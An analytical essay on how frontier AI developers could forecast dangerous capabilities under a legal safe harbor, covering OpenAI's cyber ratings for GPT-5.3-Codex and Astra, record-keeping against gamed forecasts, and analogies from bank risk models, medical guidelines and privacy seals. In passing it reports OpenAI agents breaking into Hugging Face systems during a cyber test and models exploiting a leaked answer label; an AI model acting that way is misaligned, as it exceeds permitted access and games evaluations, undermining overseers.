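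## What developers forecast and record today

Frontier developers publish long accounts of how they tested a new model, but very little about what they expected it to do before they trained it. Their safety frameworks set out the rules they intend to follow, and the system cards they release with new models give test results.

### Published forecasts

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It identifies nine common elements, such as capability thresholds, protection for model weights and conditions for halting development, but forecasting is not one of them. The three companies named here all define dangerous levels of ability and say when they will test their models.

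A survey of common elements can miss something that only one company does. This one dates from December 2025, so it also omits anything Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in 2026. It is therefore only weak evidence that these two companies publish no numerical forecast, method, interval or later comparison with results.

In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) described processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks. But its recent public forecasts of cyber skills contain few numbers. For example, in November 2025, OpenAI judged that its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach "High", the lower of the framework's two danger levels, but expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future".

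OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gave some of the reasoning a month later. Scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden string, had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and planned as though each new model could reach High.

Nobody could score this forecast, because it has no probability, interval or date. The trend could not have continued on this test, since another 49-point rise would have taken the score past 100%. OpenAI's later system cards compare each model's cyber scores with those of earlier models rather than with a prediction, although the company did compare GPT-4's coding scores with a prediction in 2023.

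OpenAI may make better forecasts in private. Developers are asked for timeline estimates under the EU's code of practice, so OpenAI may also include some in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote partly to address the code (OpenAI, 2026).

### GPT-5.3-Codex, a precaution

OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards before the company releases a model at the "High" level, and suitable security while it develops one. A model at the upper level, "Critical", needs safeguards during development even if the company does not plan to release it. A forecast before training would therefore be most useful for Critical models.

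OpenAI first applied the High cyber safeguards in February 2026, to GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) admits that the company had no definitive evidence that the model was High. But the model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests:

- On professional capture-the-flag challenges, it matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
- On CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex.
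- On Cyber Range, which requires complete attacks on simulated networks, it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for High. Irregular, a security company that tested a near-final version, found that it solved none of the multi-stage attacks in a suite called CyScenarioBench. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman nevertheless said the model "hits" High. The system card's wording fits the evidence better. The rating was a precaution based on tests of an existing model, and it does not show whether the November 2025 forecast was right.

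The margin may also have been narrow. GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on "operational consistency", which the card associates with CVE-Bench. If CVE-Bench was the deciding test, the threshold was between 87% and 90%. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, that gap is about three successful attempts, which could easily be due to chance.

### Astra, from a warning to a finding

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It cited expert assessments and internal tests from "the past few days", but gave no scores or probability.

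The announcement reported a test result rather than a forecast, because OpenAI had tested an existing checkpoint of Astra while the model was still in development. Because of that result, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) still called the evidence preliminary. It reports that OpenAI had already required monitoring whenever its most capable models used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Because of the determination, OpenAI required monitoring after 7 August whenever Astra used tools for any purpose.

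OpenAI may therefore have had a Critical model for some time without all the safeguards it later considered necessary. A forecast before training is meant to close this gap. The gap was probably smaller because OpenAI had already tightened security in July, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first Critical model, based on further tests that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described two days later. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, into working attacks.

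OpenAI suspected that Astra had memorized some of the answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different published one. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws.

OpenAI's experts also gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, but no ideas for how to proceed. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then realized that this version lacked some of the usual defenses, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

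The evidence is strong, but Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and people could disagree about whether Astra's successes meet that definition.

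A court would have the same difficulty if a developer had forecast "below Critical" and the regulator claimed the forecast was wrong. A company can reasonably use a broad definition for its own decisions, but a safe harbor needs a score on a named test.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a forecast of whether Astra would reach Critical, so there was no missed forecast for a safe harbor to cover. Fitting a curve to some of the earlier results would not have helped much. On CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.3-Codex solved no challenges in February, and by September Astra had solved nine of ten at least once. Even if the challenges stayed the same, a forecaster in February would have had a score of zero and no trend to extrapolate.

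Another approach is to give every frontier run the strictest protection, so that nobody has to predict which runs might produce a dangerous model. OpenAI has moved in this direction. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) recommends training frontier models without live internet access and describes a safety review before a model advances to the next stage.

But these measures are expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring alone takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Forecasts are most valuable to a developer that cannot afford these measures for every run.

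### What a fuller forecast would contain

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template written from the perspective of an imaginary developer. METR does not present it as an ideal framework, but it has a section for estimating when the developer's models will reach the next risk level. The developer fills in:

- the probability of exceeding its current highest level within a stated number of months
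- the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for when this will happen
- its justification, assumptions and main sources of uncertainty.

A developer might estimate a 60% chance of crossing a capability threshold within 12 months, with a 10th percentile of 4 months and higher percentiles at 10 and 30 months. This estimate is specific enough to score, unlike "in the near future". If the developer crossed the threshold after 3 months, the forecast would look poor, but even with good forecasts, one event in ten should happen before the 10th percentile. It would therefore take a series of such estimates to show whether the developer's probabilities were reliable.

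The template estimates when the company will cross a threshold, but a safe harbor needs a forecast for a particular training run. If the run ended after 6 months, the template's example would imply only that the chance the company had crossed the threshold by then was between 10% and 50%. To forecast the run itself, the developer would have to add the planned compute and data, the named test, the elicitation effort, and an interval for the finished model's score.

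OpenAI already publishes some thresholds that would suit such a forecast. The Astra card includes a test in which the model predicts how well altered virus shells assemble. The preliminary warning level is 0.600, and Astra scored 0.528, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529. Before training the next model, OpenAI could forecast a score between, say, 0.50 and 0.58, and later publish the actual score beside the forecast. OpenAI says thresholds are difficult to set for several other biology tests, so the thresholds may change too.

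METR's template also suggests short tests each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) doubles. This schedule is poor near the end of a run, because the second half contains at most one such test. The template partly addresses this by adding tests after each post-training phase, but it does not mention changes in the data mixture, which also require a test.

### The record behind the forecast

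A regulator cannot tell from the forecast alone whether the developer followed the approved procedure, so the developer would also have to keep records.

| Record | Abuse it would expose |
|---|---|
| A time-stamped filing before training, with the forecast, its interval and the training plan | Writing the forecast after seeing early results |
| Every small run launched, including failed and discarded ones | Keeping only the runs that give a low forecast |
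| Exact versions of the data, code and tests | Removing relevant data from the small runs, or switching to an easier threshold test |
| Every curve tried | Choosing the curve with the most convenient answer |
| Elicitation effort: prompts, tools, attempts, time limits and treatment of refusals | Testing a model badly so that it seems weak |
| Every checkpoint result, with the time someone read it | Ignoring or delaying a warning |
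| Every deviation, with a reason written at the time | Changing the plan quietly and inventing an excuse later |

Discarded runs matter because small models' scores vary by chance. Suppose repeating a run with a different random starting point typically moves its score by 2 points. In the earlier hypothetical example, the developer could train the largest of the five small models three times and keep the lowest score, then train the smallest three times and keep the highest. On average, this would lower the forecast from 38% to about 34%, and the extra runs would use only 2% as much compute as the main run. A complete log would list all nine runs, including the four the developer left out of the forecast.

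The software that assigns work to the chips could log each run as it starts, before anyone knows its score. If each entry contained a hash of the previous one, deleting an entry would break the chain. The developer could still rebuild the whole chain later, so it would have to send the latest hash to the regulator every day. Even then, the log would not include a small run on chips rented elsewhere. The smallest run in the invented case used 0.01% of the main run's compute, too little for an auditor to notice in the bills.

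The list of curves is the least reliable record, because an engineer can fit a curve on a laptop in seconds and tell nobody. The developer should give the raw scores to the certifier who checks its forecast. The certifier could then fit every permitted curve, and the developer would gain little by hiding one.

Test versions need care because developers sometimes retire tests. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench because models had become too good at them. A developer that had based a forecast on either test would still have to run it on the finished model, even if it now had a better test. OpenAI similarly reported results from two biology tests one last time before retiring them.

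One of those biology tests also had a flaw. Its questions were supposed to hide how many of the five options were correct, but some unfinished models worked out the number from a label containing "single_true". OpenAI found the problem by examining transcripts, which is a good reason to make developers keep them as well as scores.

Published summaries can contain mistakes that readers can't resolve without the original results. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, the table of Cyber Range results shows GPT-5.2-Codex solving a scenario called Leaked Token, but the text below the table says that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the only earlier model to solve it.

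Whether a model is found to be above a threshold can depend on the elicitation records. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly on a test of practical knowledge about biological threats, but it refused to answer many of them. Counting refusals as correct raised its score to 90%, above OpenAI's warning level of 80%. OpenAI reported both figures, but a developer trying to stay below the threshold would prefer to report only the first. Time limits can also change the result. If the browser test had ended after 24 hours, OpenAI would have recorded a failure.

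The dates of checkpoint results can also be unclear. OpenAI wrote on 7 August that it had reached its conclusion about Astra "last night", but its 18 August statement dates the determination to 7 August. If safety duties begin when the developer learns of a result, the record should show when the test finished and when someone first read the score, though the difference hardly matters in a public announcement.

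Some deviations are innocent. OpenAI ran only 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 challenges on GPT-5.3-Codex and disclosed that technical problems were the reason. The model scored 90% on those 34, so its score on the full set could have been anywhere from about 77% to 92%. A developer that didn't have to explain omissions might leave out the challenges its model was likely to solve.

### Keeping the record confidential

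A complete record would give a competitor much of the information it needs to copy the model, and it could also help attackers. When OpenAI published the Astra card, it withheld product names and technical details because vendors might not yet have fixed the flaws Astra had found. If every developer sent its full records to one agency, that agency would become an obvious target for spies.

Developers already share more information with selected outsiders than with the public. OpenAI publishes a summary of its internal report on safeguards but shows its scenarios for biological attacks only to selected outsiders. It also let Irregular and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, test Astra before release. However, testing a model does not reveal its data mixture or the small training runs used to make a forecast.

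One possible answer is sealed filing, in which the developer keeps the records and files only their hashes. The regulator must be able to read the forecast itself, because it determines which duties apply. The regulator must also accept only one set of hashes for each forecast. Otherwise, a developer could file hashes for ten versions of its records and later reveal only the most flattering one.

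But a matching hash does not show that the original record was true. The regulator therefore has to open some records even when the forecast proves right. If the developer hashes each entry separately, it can show one without revealing the others. If 5 of 200 entries are false, an inspector who compares a random sample of 20 with the original computer logs has a 41% chance of finding at least one false entry. A sample of 60 gives an 84% chance.

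Another option is on-site inspection, in which inspectors would read the records on the developer's own computers and take away only their conclusions. They could also ask the developer to repeat a small run while they watched. The smallest run in the invented case would take about 530 Nvidia A100 chips for a week at their rated speed, which a frontier developer could easily spare. However, the developer controls the computers and could show inspectors altered logs unless it had already filed hashes of the originals, so inspection and sealed filing work better together.

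Inspectors would also learn valuable secrets and might later want jobs at rival companies. The law could bar them from such jobs for a year or two, but that would make it harder to recruit people who understand frontier training.

Developers should eventually publish a small part of the record: the forecast, its interval, the name of the test and the final score. Outsiders could then run backtests without learning much about how the developer trained the model. Publishing before training might tell competitors what to expect, so the developer could wait until release. But some models are never released, and OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so the law should also set a deadline, such as one year after training ends.

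## Field studies of approved methods in banking, medicine and online privacy

Banks, doctors and websites already work under rules that reward them for using an approved method or holding a certificate. Researchers have found box-ticking in some of these fields, but the word covers three different problems:

- gaming, in which a firm uses a valid method but shades the inputs and choices that the method leaves to it
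- minimal effort, in which a firm follows the method honestly and does nothing more
- adverse selection, in which weak firms are the keenest to get the certificate.

A regulator can fight gaming by checking inputs, and adverse selection by checking applicants. Neither check does much about minimal effort. The remedy for that is to leave some of the penalty in place.

### How supervisors approve and test a bank's risk model

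Banking is the closest parallel to capability forecasting, because large banks predict how much they could lose, and those predictions determine how much capital they must hold. Capital is money from shareholders, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Because capital is expensive, banks gain from predicting small losses, much as a developer gains from forecasting a weak model. Approval of a bank's method lets the bank rely on its own numbers but does not shield it from lawsuits.

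A bank reports a value-at-risk for its trading, a loss it should exceed on only one day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) introduced a standard backtest for these predictions. Supervisors count the exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year, and place the bank in one of three zones. The required capital is roughly the bank's average value-at-risk for a ten-day holding period, times a multiplier that depends on the zone.

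| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 | Nothing special |
| Yellow (now called amber) | 5 to 9 | Between 3 and 4 | Asks the bank to prove that its model is sound |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | Presumes that the model is faulty, and may suspend it |

The yellow zone exists because a count of exceptions can't reliably distinguish bad luck from a faulty model. An accurate model averages 2.5 exceptions a year, but the Basel Committee calculates that it will have exactly five in 6.7% of years, and the chance of five or more is about 11%. A faulty model can also pass by chance. If losses exceed the reported figure on 2% of days instead of 1%, the bank still has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone. Ten exceptions are much stronger evidence, since an accurate model would produce that many only about once in 4,000 years.

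In the yellow zone, the burden of proof is on the bank. The supervisor can ask for detailed data on the bank's positions and trading during the day to find the cause of each exception. A programming error or wrong data counts against the model. A sudden market move that no reasonable model would have predicted may be bad luck, and some losses come from trades made after the bank had calculated its risk for the day. An AI regulator could use a developer's records in the same way after a forecast miss.

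But the regulator would have far fewer results to count. If it tolerated up to two misses in ten forecasts, a developer whose forecasts miss 10% of the time would pass 93% of the time, and one whose forecasts miss 20% of the time would still pass 68% of the time. A backtest this short would often fail to expose a mediocre method, so the regulator would have to rely mainly on investigating individual misses.

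### Trading risk that banks underreported

Banks have considerable freedom in building these models, for instance in how they estimate price swings from past data. *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines whether banks use this freedom to report less risk when they are short of capital. The study uses 497 quarterly observations of reported risk and exceptions from 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013.

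An accurate model should produce 0.63 exceptions a quarter however risky the bank is, because a riskier bank should report a higher value-at-risk. The average was 0.54 over the whole period, but 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. The models would have passed a test over the whole period, although they failed during the crisis, when accurate reports mattered most.

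To test whether incentives mattered, Begley and colleagues compared each bank with itself over time and controlled for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. After a bank's capital ratio fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. They estimate that this corresponds to underreporting risk by about 20%.

The banks that lost the most capital in the crisis may also have had the worst models, so Begley and colleagues looked at the border between the green and yellow zones. A bank just below the border has a stronger reason to avoid another exception than a bank already above it. Banks with up to three exceptions in the previous three quarters averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, while banks with four to eight averaged 2.38. Begley and colleagues argue that model quality is unlikely to change abruptly at exactly this point.

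This test is weaker than the gap suggests, because the group above the border had only 24 observations and a bank with many recent exceptions may just have a bad model. Another result suggests gaming more strongly. When banks had little capital, their reported risk responded less to past swings in the stock market, as would happen if they were choosing convenient estimates of volatility.

The size of the penalty may explain why some banks took the chance. If a bank understates its value-at-risk by 20% and its daily results follow a normal curve, it will have about eight exceptions a year instead of 2.5, and the backtest will detect this roughly nine times out of ten. But the bank saves capital until then. Even afterwards, it needs more capital than an honest bank in the green zone only if its multiplier exceeds 3.75 (0.8 × 3.75 = 3). It also faces extra scrutiny, but a bank that urgently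 needs capital may accept that.

A developer in a hurry to start a training run might make the same trade if it would not face a fine until a year later. This is another reason to start the safety duties as soon as a checkpoint test contradicts the forecast.

The zones may also have encouraged caution. In the calm years before the crisis, banks had only about a seventh of the exceptions that accurate models would have produced, so they were reporting more risk than they needed to. Begley and colleagues suggest that banks may have done this partly to stay out of the yellow zone. Fear of an investigation can therefore make forecasters who use an approved method more cautious, at least when caution costs them little.

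### Loan models after approval

Banks also predict how likely each borrower is to default within a year. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studies what happened when Germany began to base capital requirements on these predictions in 2007. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 applied to use their own models.

To get approval, a bank had to file a plan that listed its loan portfolios and the date each would move to the new system. It also had to show that it had used each model internally for at least three years and that the model was suitable for managing risk. Supervisors then examined the models one by one and held back those that performed badly. After approval, the bank had to check each model every year and correct it if defaults did not match its predictions.

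Because approval took up to five years, a company often had loans from two banks, one that already used its approved model to set its own capital requirement and one that was still waiting for approval. Both banks had to predict the chance that the company would default within a year, but only the first could hold less capital by predicting a lower chance.

Behn and colleagues report that default predictions for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower where they affected capital. Across all loans from 2008 to 2012, the average prediction also moved in the opposite direction from actual defaults.

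| | Approved models | Models awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate on the loans | 8.8% | 7.9% |

If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed about €34.7 billion more capital, a 76% increase for the part of these loans without collateral. The error was largest where underestimating defaults reduced required capital the most. In the quarter of loans with the lowest predictions, banks expected 0.06% of borrowers to default, but 0.53% did. Banks with little capital to spare also predicted lower default rates than better-capitalized banks did for the same borrower.

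The approved models were slightly better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. Approval therefore seems to have selected good methods, but the banks then used them to produce risk estimates that were too low. This is the clearest field evidence of gaming a valid method, and a warning to any certifier that plans to approve a forecasting procedure and then trust its output.

Behn and colleagues traced how the bias could get past supervisors, though they do not accuse the banks of fraud. When a portfolio moved to the new system, predictions for its existing loans did not change much, perhaps because a sudden drop would have attracted attention. But in 2009, banks underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before it. Some inputs, such as the quality of a company's management, require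 judgment, so a bank could leave out bad news without changing the approved formula. AI developers could bias a forecast in a similar way through their choices about prompts and tuning.

Part of this has an innocent explanation. If several banks offer a company a loan, the bank with the most optimistic prediction may charge the least and win the loan, so banks end up with the loans their models misjudged. But banks charged higher interest rates on loans in the approved group, which suggests that they knew these loans were risky and that misjudgment isn't the full explanation, although Behn and colleagues could estimate rates for only a small share of those loans. Approval may also have frozen the models and kept banks from correcting them, but this is less likely because the mismatch between required capital and actual losses was larger where banks had more freedom.

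Supervisors understandably missed the problem, because they had hundreds of models to check, looked at them one at a time, and did not see the interest rates. A certifier of AI forecasts could look for the equivalent of an interest rate, a prediction that the developer risks its own money on. If a developer files a forecast of weak coding ability while promising customers a model that can replace senior engineers, the certifier should ask why.

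One of the German rules could also help prevent adverse selection. A bank that joined eventually had to bring in nearly all its portfolios and could not move individual loans in or out. A forecasting safe harbor could similarly require a developer to enter every frontier run and every listed capability, not only the forecasts it privately doubts.

### What made banks report more risk

In November 2014, the European Central Bank took over the supervision of large banks in the euro area, while national supervisors kept the smaller ones. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) compares German banks from both groups that lent to the same companies. Both groups were under the same capital rules, and the only change was in who checked the large banks' models.

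Before the change, the large banks reported risk weights (the percentages that convert a loan into required capital) 8.2 points lower than small banks did for the same company, yet they lost about 0.6 percentage points more on these loans. After the change, the large banks' risk weights rose by about 7 points compared with the small banks', and their predicted chances of default rose by 4.1%. Actual loan losses did not change, so the large banks were probably reporting the same risks more fully.

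Haselmann and colleagues think national supervisors had been too close to the large banks. As evidence, they report a larger increase at banks whose new supervisory team included fewer people from the home country. An AI certifier that works with only three or four developers, and perhaps hires from them, could easily become too close to them as well.

Under the distant central supervisor, the large banks' models also became worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones among safer loans, and the spread of their predictions narrowed by 6% compared with banks under national supervision. Haselmann and colleagues attribute this to the central supervisor having less information about the banks. Banks may also have made only a minimal effort, no longer refining predictions that the new supervisor was unlikely to appreciate, but the study does not test that. Some of the risk moved to small banks,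 as the large banks cut lending to the same companies by about 10% more than small banks did and risky borrowers relied more on the small ones.

According to GlobalCapital's *ECB*, the European Central Bank's direct inspection of banks' internal models was expected to raise reported risk further, increasing risk-weighted assets, the total on which capital requirements depend, by 12%. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* lets supervisors withdraw permission from a single trading desk. An AI certifier could likewise withdraw approval for one capability while leaving the rest of a developer's procedure in place.

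Some experts have concluded that detailed models are not worth the trouble. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, stress the advantages of simpler measures such as the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets regardless of risk. The closest equivalent in AI is a threshold for training compute, which is crude but leaves a developer much less to argue about. European rules have also begun to let banks go back to the standard method. An ECB newsletter (2025) described an arrangement, valid until July 2027, under which banks can apply to stop using their own models for whole classes of loans.

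### Doctors who follow clinical guidelines

A doctor is normally liable for malpractice if their care fell below an accepted standard and harmed the patient. In a lawsuit, each side hires experts to argue what that standard was. A guideline safe harbor replaces part of this argument with a published document, such as a list of the tests to do before surgery, and protects a doctor who followed it.

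In the 1990s, Maine's Medical Liability Demonstration Project let participating doctors use compliance with guidelines as an affirmative defense in malpractice suits. Participation was voluntary, and the project covered about 20 guidelines in anesthesiology, emergency medicine, obstetrics and gynecology, and radiology. Patients could not use the guidelines to show that a participating doctor had been careless unless the doctor brought them up first. The project therefore protected doctors who complied without making it riskier to ignore a guideline.

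Doctors hardly ever used the defense in court, so it can't have been very important to the people it was meant to attract. Maine's insurance bureau found no measurable effect on malpractice claims, settlement costs or premiums. But the project was not a randomized trial, and a small state has too few malpractice cases to reveal a modest effect. The guidelines may also have changed what doctors did without changing how often patients sued.

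In a 2014 article in *Health Affairs*, Allen Kachalia and others reviewed 266 malpractice claims in Oregon from 2002 to 2009 and asked how each would have ended if the state had protected doctors who followed guidelines. The protection would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favor in about 1% of them, or roughly three claims. It could matter only if a relevant guideline existed, the doctor had followed it, and the patient would otherwise probably have won, and few claims met all three conditions.

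The reviewers had to guess how courts would have decided, and old claims cannot show whether a new law would have changed doctors' behavior. As the article's title suggests, the greatest effect might be on patient safety, if the law persuaded more doctors to follow good guidelines, but the study could not observe this.

These results are a problem for a narrow forecasting safe harbor, which would cover only short extrapolations on well-studied tests. If most disputed misses came from post-training or new kinds of tests, the protection would rarely apply, and developers would have little reason to pay for it. A certifier might then be tempted to approve procedures for cases that nobody knows how to forecast.

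There is better evidence that doctors respond to the standard itself. Some US states switched from judging doctors by local practice to judging them by a national standard. Michael Frakes's *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (2013) found that the switch closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a state's use of certain treatments and the national average. Doctors moved towards the legal standard, as Morse's theory of safe harbors would predict.

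Frakes's finding is probably the closest the medical evidence comes to showing minimal effort, but it isn't proof. Frakes measured how often doctors used treatments such as cesarean sections, and more of a treatment is not always better care, so a doctor who moved towards the average could have been improving. To show minimal effort, a study would have to find careful doctors dropping useful precautions because a guideline did not list them. Neither the Maine project nor the Oregon review looked for that.

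### Privacy seals on websites

The strongest evidence of adverse selection comes from online privacy. TRUSTe, a private company, sold a seal that websites could display if they met its privacy rules. Visitors could not easily check how a site handled their data, so the seal was valuable to sites they had no reason to trust.

In *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results* (2011), Benjamin Edelman tested whether sites with a TRUSTe seal were more trustworthy than other popular sites. He used safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that ran automated tests, such as signing up at a site with a new email address to see whether spam followed and checking downloads for harmful software. About 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of the others.

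Most sites with a seal were therefore fine, but they were more likely to be bad than sites without one. Commercial sites that collect a lot of data might be both riskier and more likely to want a seal, so Edelman repeated the comparison among complex commercial sites only and still found a significant difference. The comparison covered spam and harmful downloads rather than breaches of privacy policies, so a site could have kept every promise that TRUSTe checked and still scored badly. The result is consistent with doubtful sites wanting the seal most and TRUSTe turning too few of them away, and it does not show that getting a seal made any site worse.

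Sites with a privacy seal from a rival program, run by the US nonprofit Better Business Bureau, were slightly more trustworthy than other sites. The Bureau's checks were stricter and slower, and it certified fewer sites. Edelman did not assign sites to the programs at random, so the program's better result could have other causes, but it suggests that serious screening can prevent adverse selection.

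In 2014, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out its promised annual reviews in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. In this case the certifier itself put in minimal effort, which is a natural temptation when the companies it checks also pay it.

Adverse selection among companies would look different in frontier AI because there are only a few developers. A well-known developer does not need a certificate to attract users. But a developer with weak security has more to gain from a forecast that delays the strict duties, so it would be the most eager to find a lenient certifier. If several certifiers competed for a handful of clients, losing one would hurt a certifier much more than it would have hurt TRUSTe.

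### Certified apps for children

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a US law of 1998, requires websites and apps aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's permission before collecting personal data. Under the law's safe harbor, the FTC approves private programs with their own guidelines and treats companies that follow those guidelines as complying with the agency's rule. Of the examples in this section, this is the closest in legal form to a safe harbor run by private certifiers.

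For *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"* (2018), Irwin Reyes, Primal Wijesekera and others ran 5,855 popular free Android apps for children on modified phones and recorded what data each app sent and to whom. A majority potentially broke the law, mostly through advertising and tracking software from other companies. The researchers identified 237 apps that approved programs had certified. Many of these had the same problems, and there was little sign that certified apps behaved better than the rest.

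The findings are potential violations because only a court or the FTC can decide whether an app broke the law. But the taps on the phones were automated, so no parent could have given permission, and an app that still sent personal data was at least suspicious. The researchers tested only free apps, which depend more on advertising than paid ones do.

The 2018 study's results may reflect adverse selection, if developers of apps that collect a lot of data were more eager to get certified. They may instead reflect minimal effort, if ordinary developers wrote a proper privacy policy but never checked what their advertising software sent. Recording the same apps' traffic before and after certification could distinguish these explanations, but the study examined the apps only once.

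Either way, the results show the value of testing an app's behavior as well as reading its documents. Reading the privacy policy alone would not have revealed the data that the app's advertising software was sending. Reviewers of capability forecasts would make a similar mistake if they read a developer's description of its small runs without repeating any of them.

The FTC has since become stricter with the programs. In 2021, it removed one of them, run by Aristotle International, from its approved list after FTC staff raised concerns that Aristotle was not monitoring its members properly. In 2025, it amended the rule to require programs to publish lists of the companies and services they certify and to give the agency more information about their work. Outsiders can now pick certified apps from these lists and test them as Reyes and others did. Until someone does, it will be unclear whether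 the apps have improved.

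## How other laws approve a prediction method and keep it current

An approved forecasting procedure for AI could be out of date within months, so the law would need a quick way to update it. Several other fields have had the same problem. American laws on company forecasts, taxes and data breaches protect people who took reasonable care but still went wrong, as a safe harbor for AI developers would. Rules on air pollution and nuclear reactors offer no such protection, but regulators in both fields have approved and corrected prediction models for decades.

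### Company forecasts

Publicly traded companies often predict their own profits, and investors may sue when a prediction turns out wrong. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, once prohibited these forecasts. *Special Circumstances and Issues*, a legal guide, explains that many companies still didn't publish forecasts after the SEC lifted the ban because of the risk of lawsuits.

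The SEC adopted Rule 175 in 1979. Under its current text (Code of Federal Regulations, *Liability for certain statements by issuers*, 2024), a forecast is not fraudulent unless someone shows that the company made or reaffirmed it without a reasonable basis or disclosed it in bad faith. The rule covers documents filed with the SEC. According to Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), it does not cover press releases, social media posts or most spoken statements.

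Nobody approves a company's forecasting method beforehand, so there is no list of methods to keep current. What counts as a reasonable basis can change as forecasting improves, without any amendment to the rule. The drawback, as with any general standard, is that a company can't be sure its basis was reasonable until a court decides.

Congress added a second protection in 1995, for private lawsuits. Pillsbury's *When Is a Cautionary Statement Not Meaningful* lists three ways to qualify, and any one of them is enough:

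- the forecast is immaterial
- it comes with meaningful warnings about important factors that could change the result
- the investor cannot prove that the company knew the forecast was false or misleading.

Read literally, this means that good warnings could protect a company that knew its forecast was false.

Companies could exploit a safe harbor that requires warnings by attaching the same boilerplate to every forecast. Courts have some power to stop this. In *Asher v. Baxter International* (2004), a federal appeals court let a lawsuit continue partly because the company's warnings had stayed the same while its risks may have changed. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard found in *Carrot or Stick?* (2016) that when warnings were voluntary, companies at higher risk of lawsuits listed more risks, changed the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably. The gap narrowed after the SEC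 made the warnings compulsory, because the other companies improved. Fear of lawsuits seems to reduce boilerplate, though the companies at higher risk of lawsuits may also have had more to warn about.

Warnings would be a poor basis for protecting AI developers. An investor who reads a warning can offer less for the shares, but the public can't do anything comparable when a developer warns that its model may turn out more dangerous than forecast. Rule 175 is more useful here because it doesn't protect a forecast that is "reaffirmed" without a reasonable basis. Similarly, an AI developer that repeats its January forecast in March should need a reasonable basis for it in March.

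### Prices inside multinational companies

A multinational company can lower its taxes by choosing what its subsidiaries pay each other. If its American branch buys parts at an inflated price from a subsidiary in a low-tax country, some of the profit moves there. US law therefore requires them to use arm's-length prices, the prices unrelated companies would have agreed on. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can correct a price years later and collect the missing tax. For large corrections, it also adds a penalty of 20% of that tax, or 40% for the biggest errors.

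A company can avoid the penalty under section 6662(e) of the tax code, though not the tax itself. *Transactions between persons described in section 482* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2002) requires the company to have reasonably chosen and applied a method described in the tax regulations. The company must also have had nearly all of its documents ready when it filed its tax return, and must hand them over within 30 days of a request. It bears the burden of proving that it met these conditions.

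In one of the rule's examples, the IRS raises the income of a company with $75 million in gross receipts by $20 million. The company has sound documents for $18 million of the increase. The remaining $2 million is below the $5 million at which penalties begin for a company of that size, so the company pays no penalty. At today's 21% corporate tax rate, it would owe $4.2 million in tax on the increase with or without the documents, but without them it would also owe a penalty of about $1.7 million.

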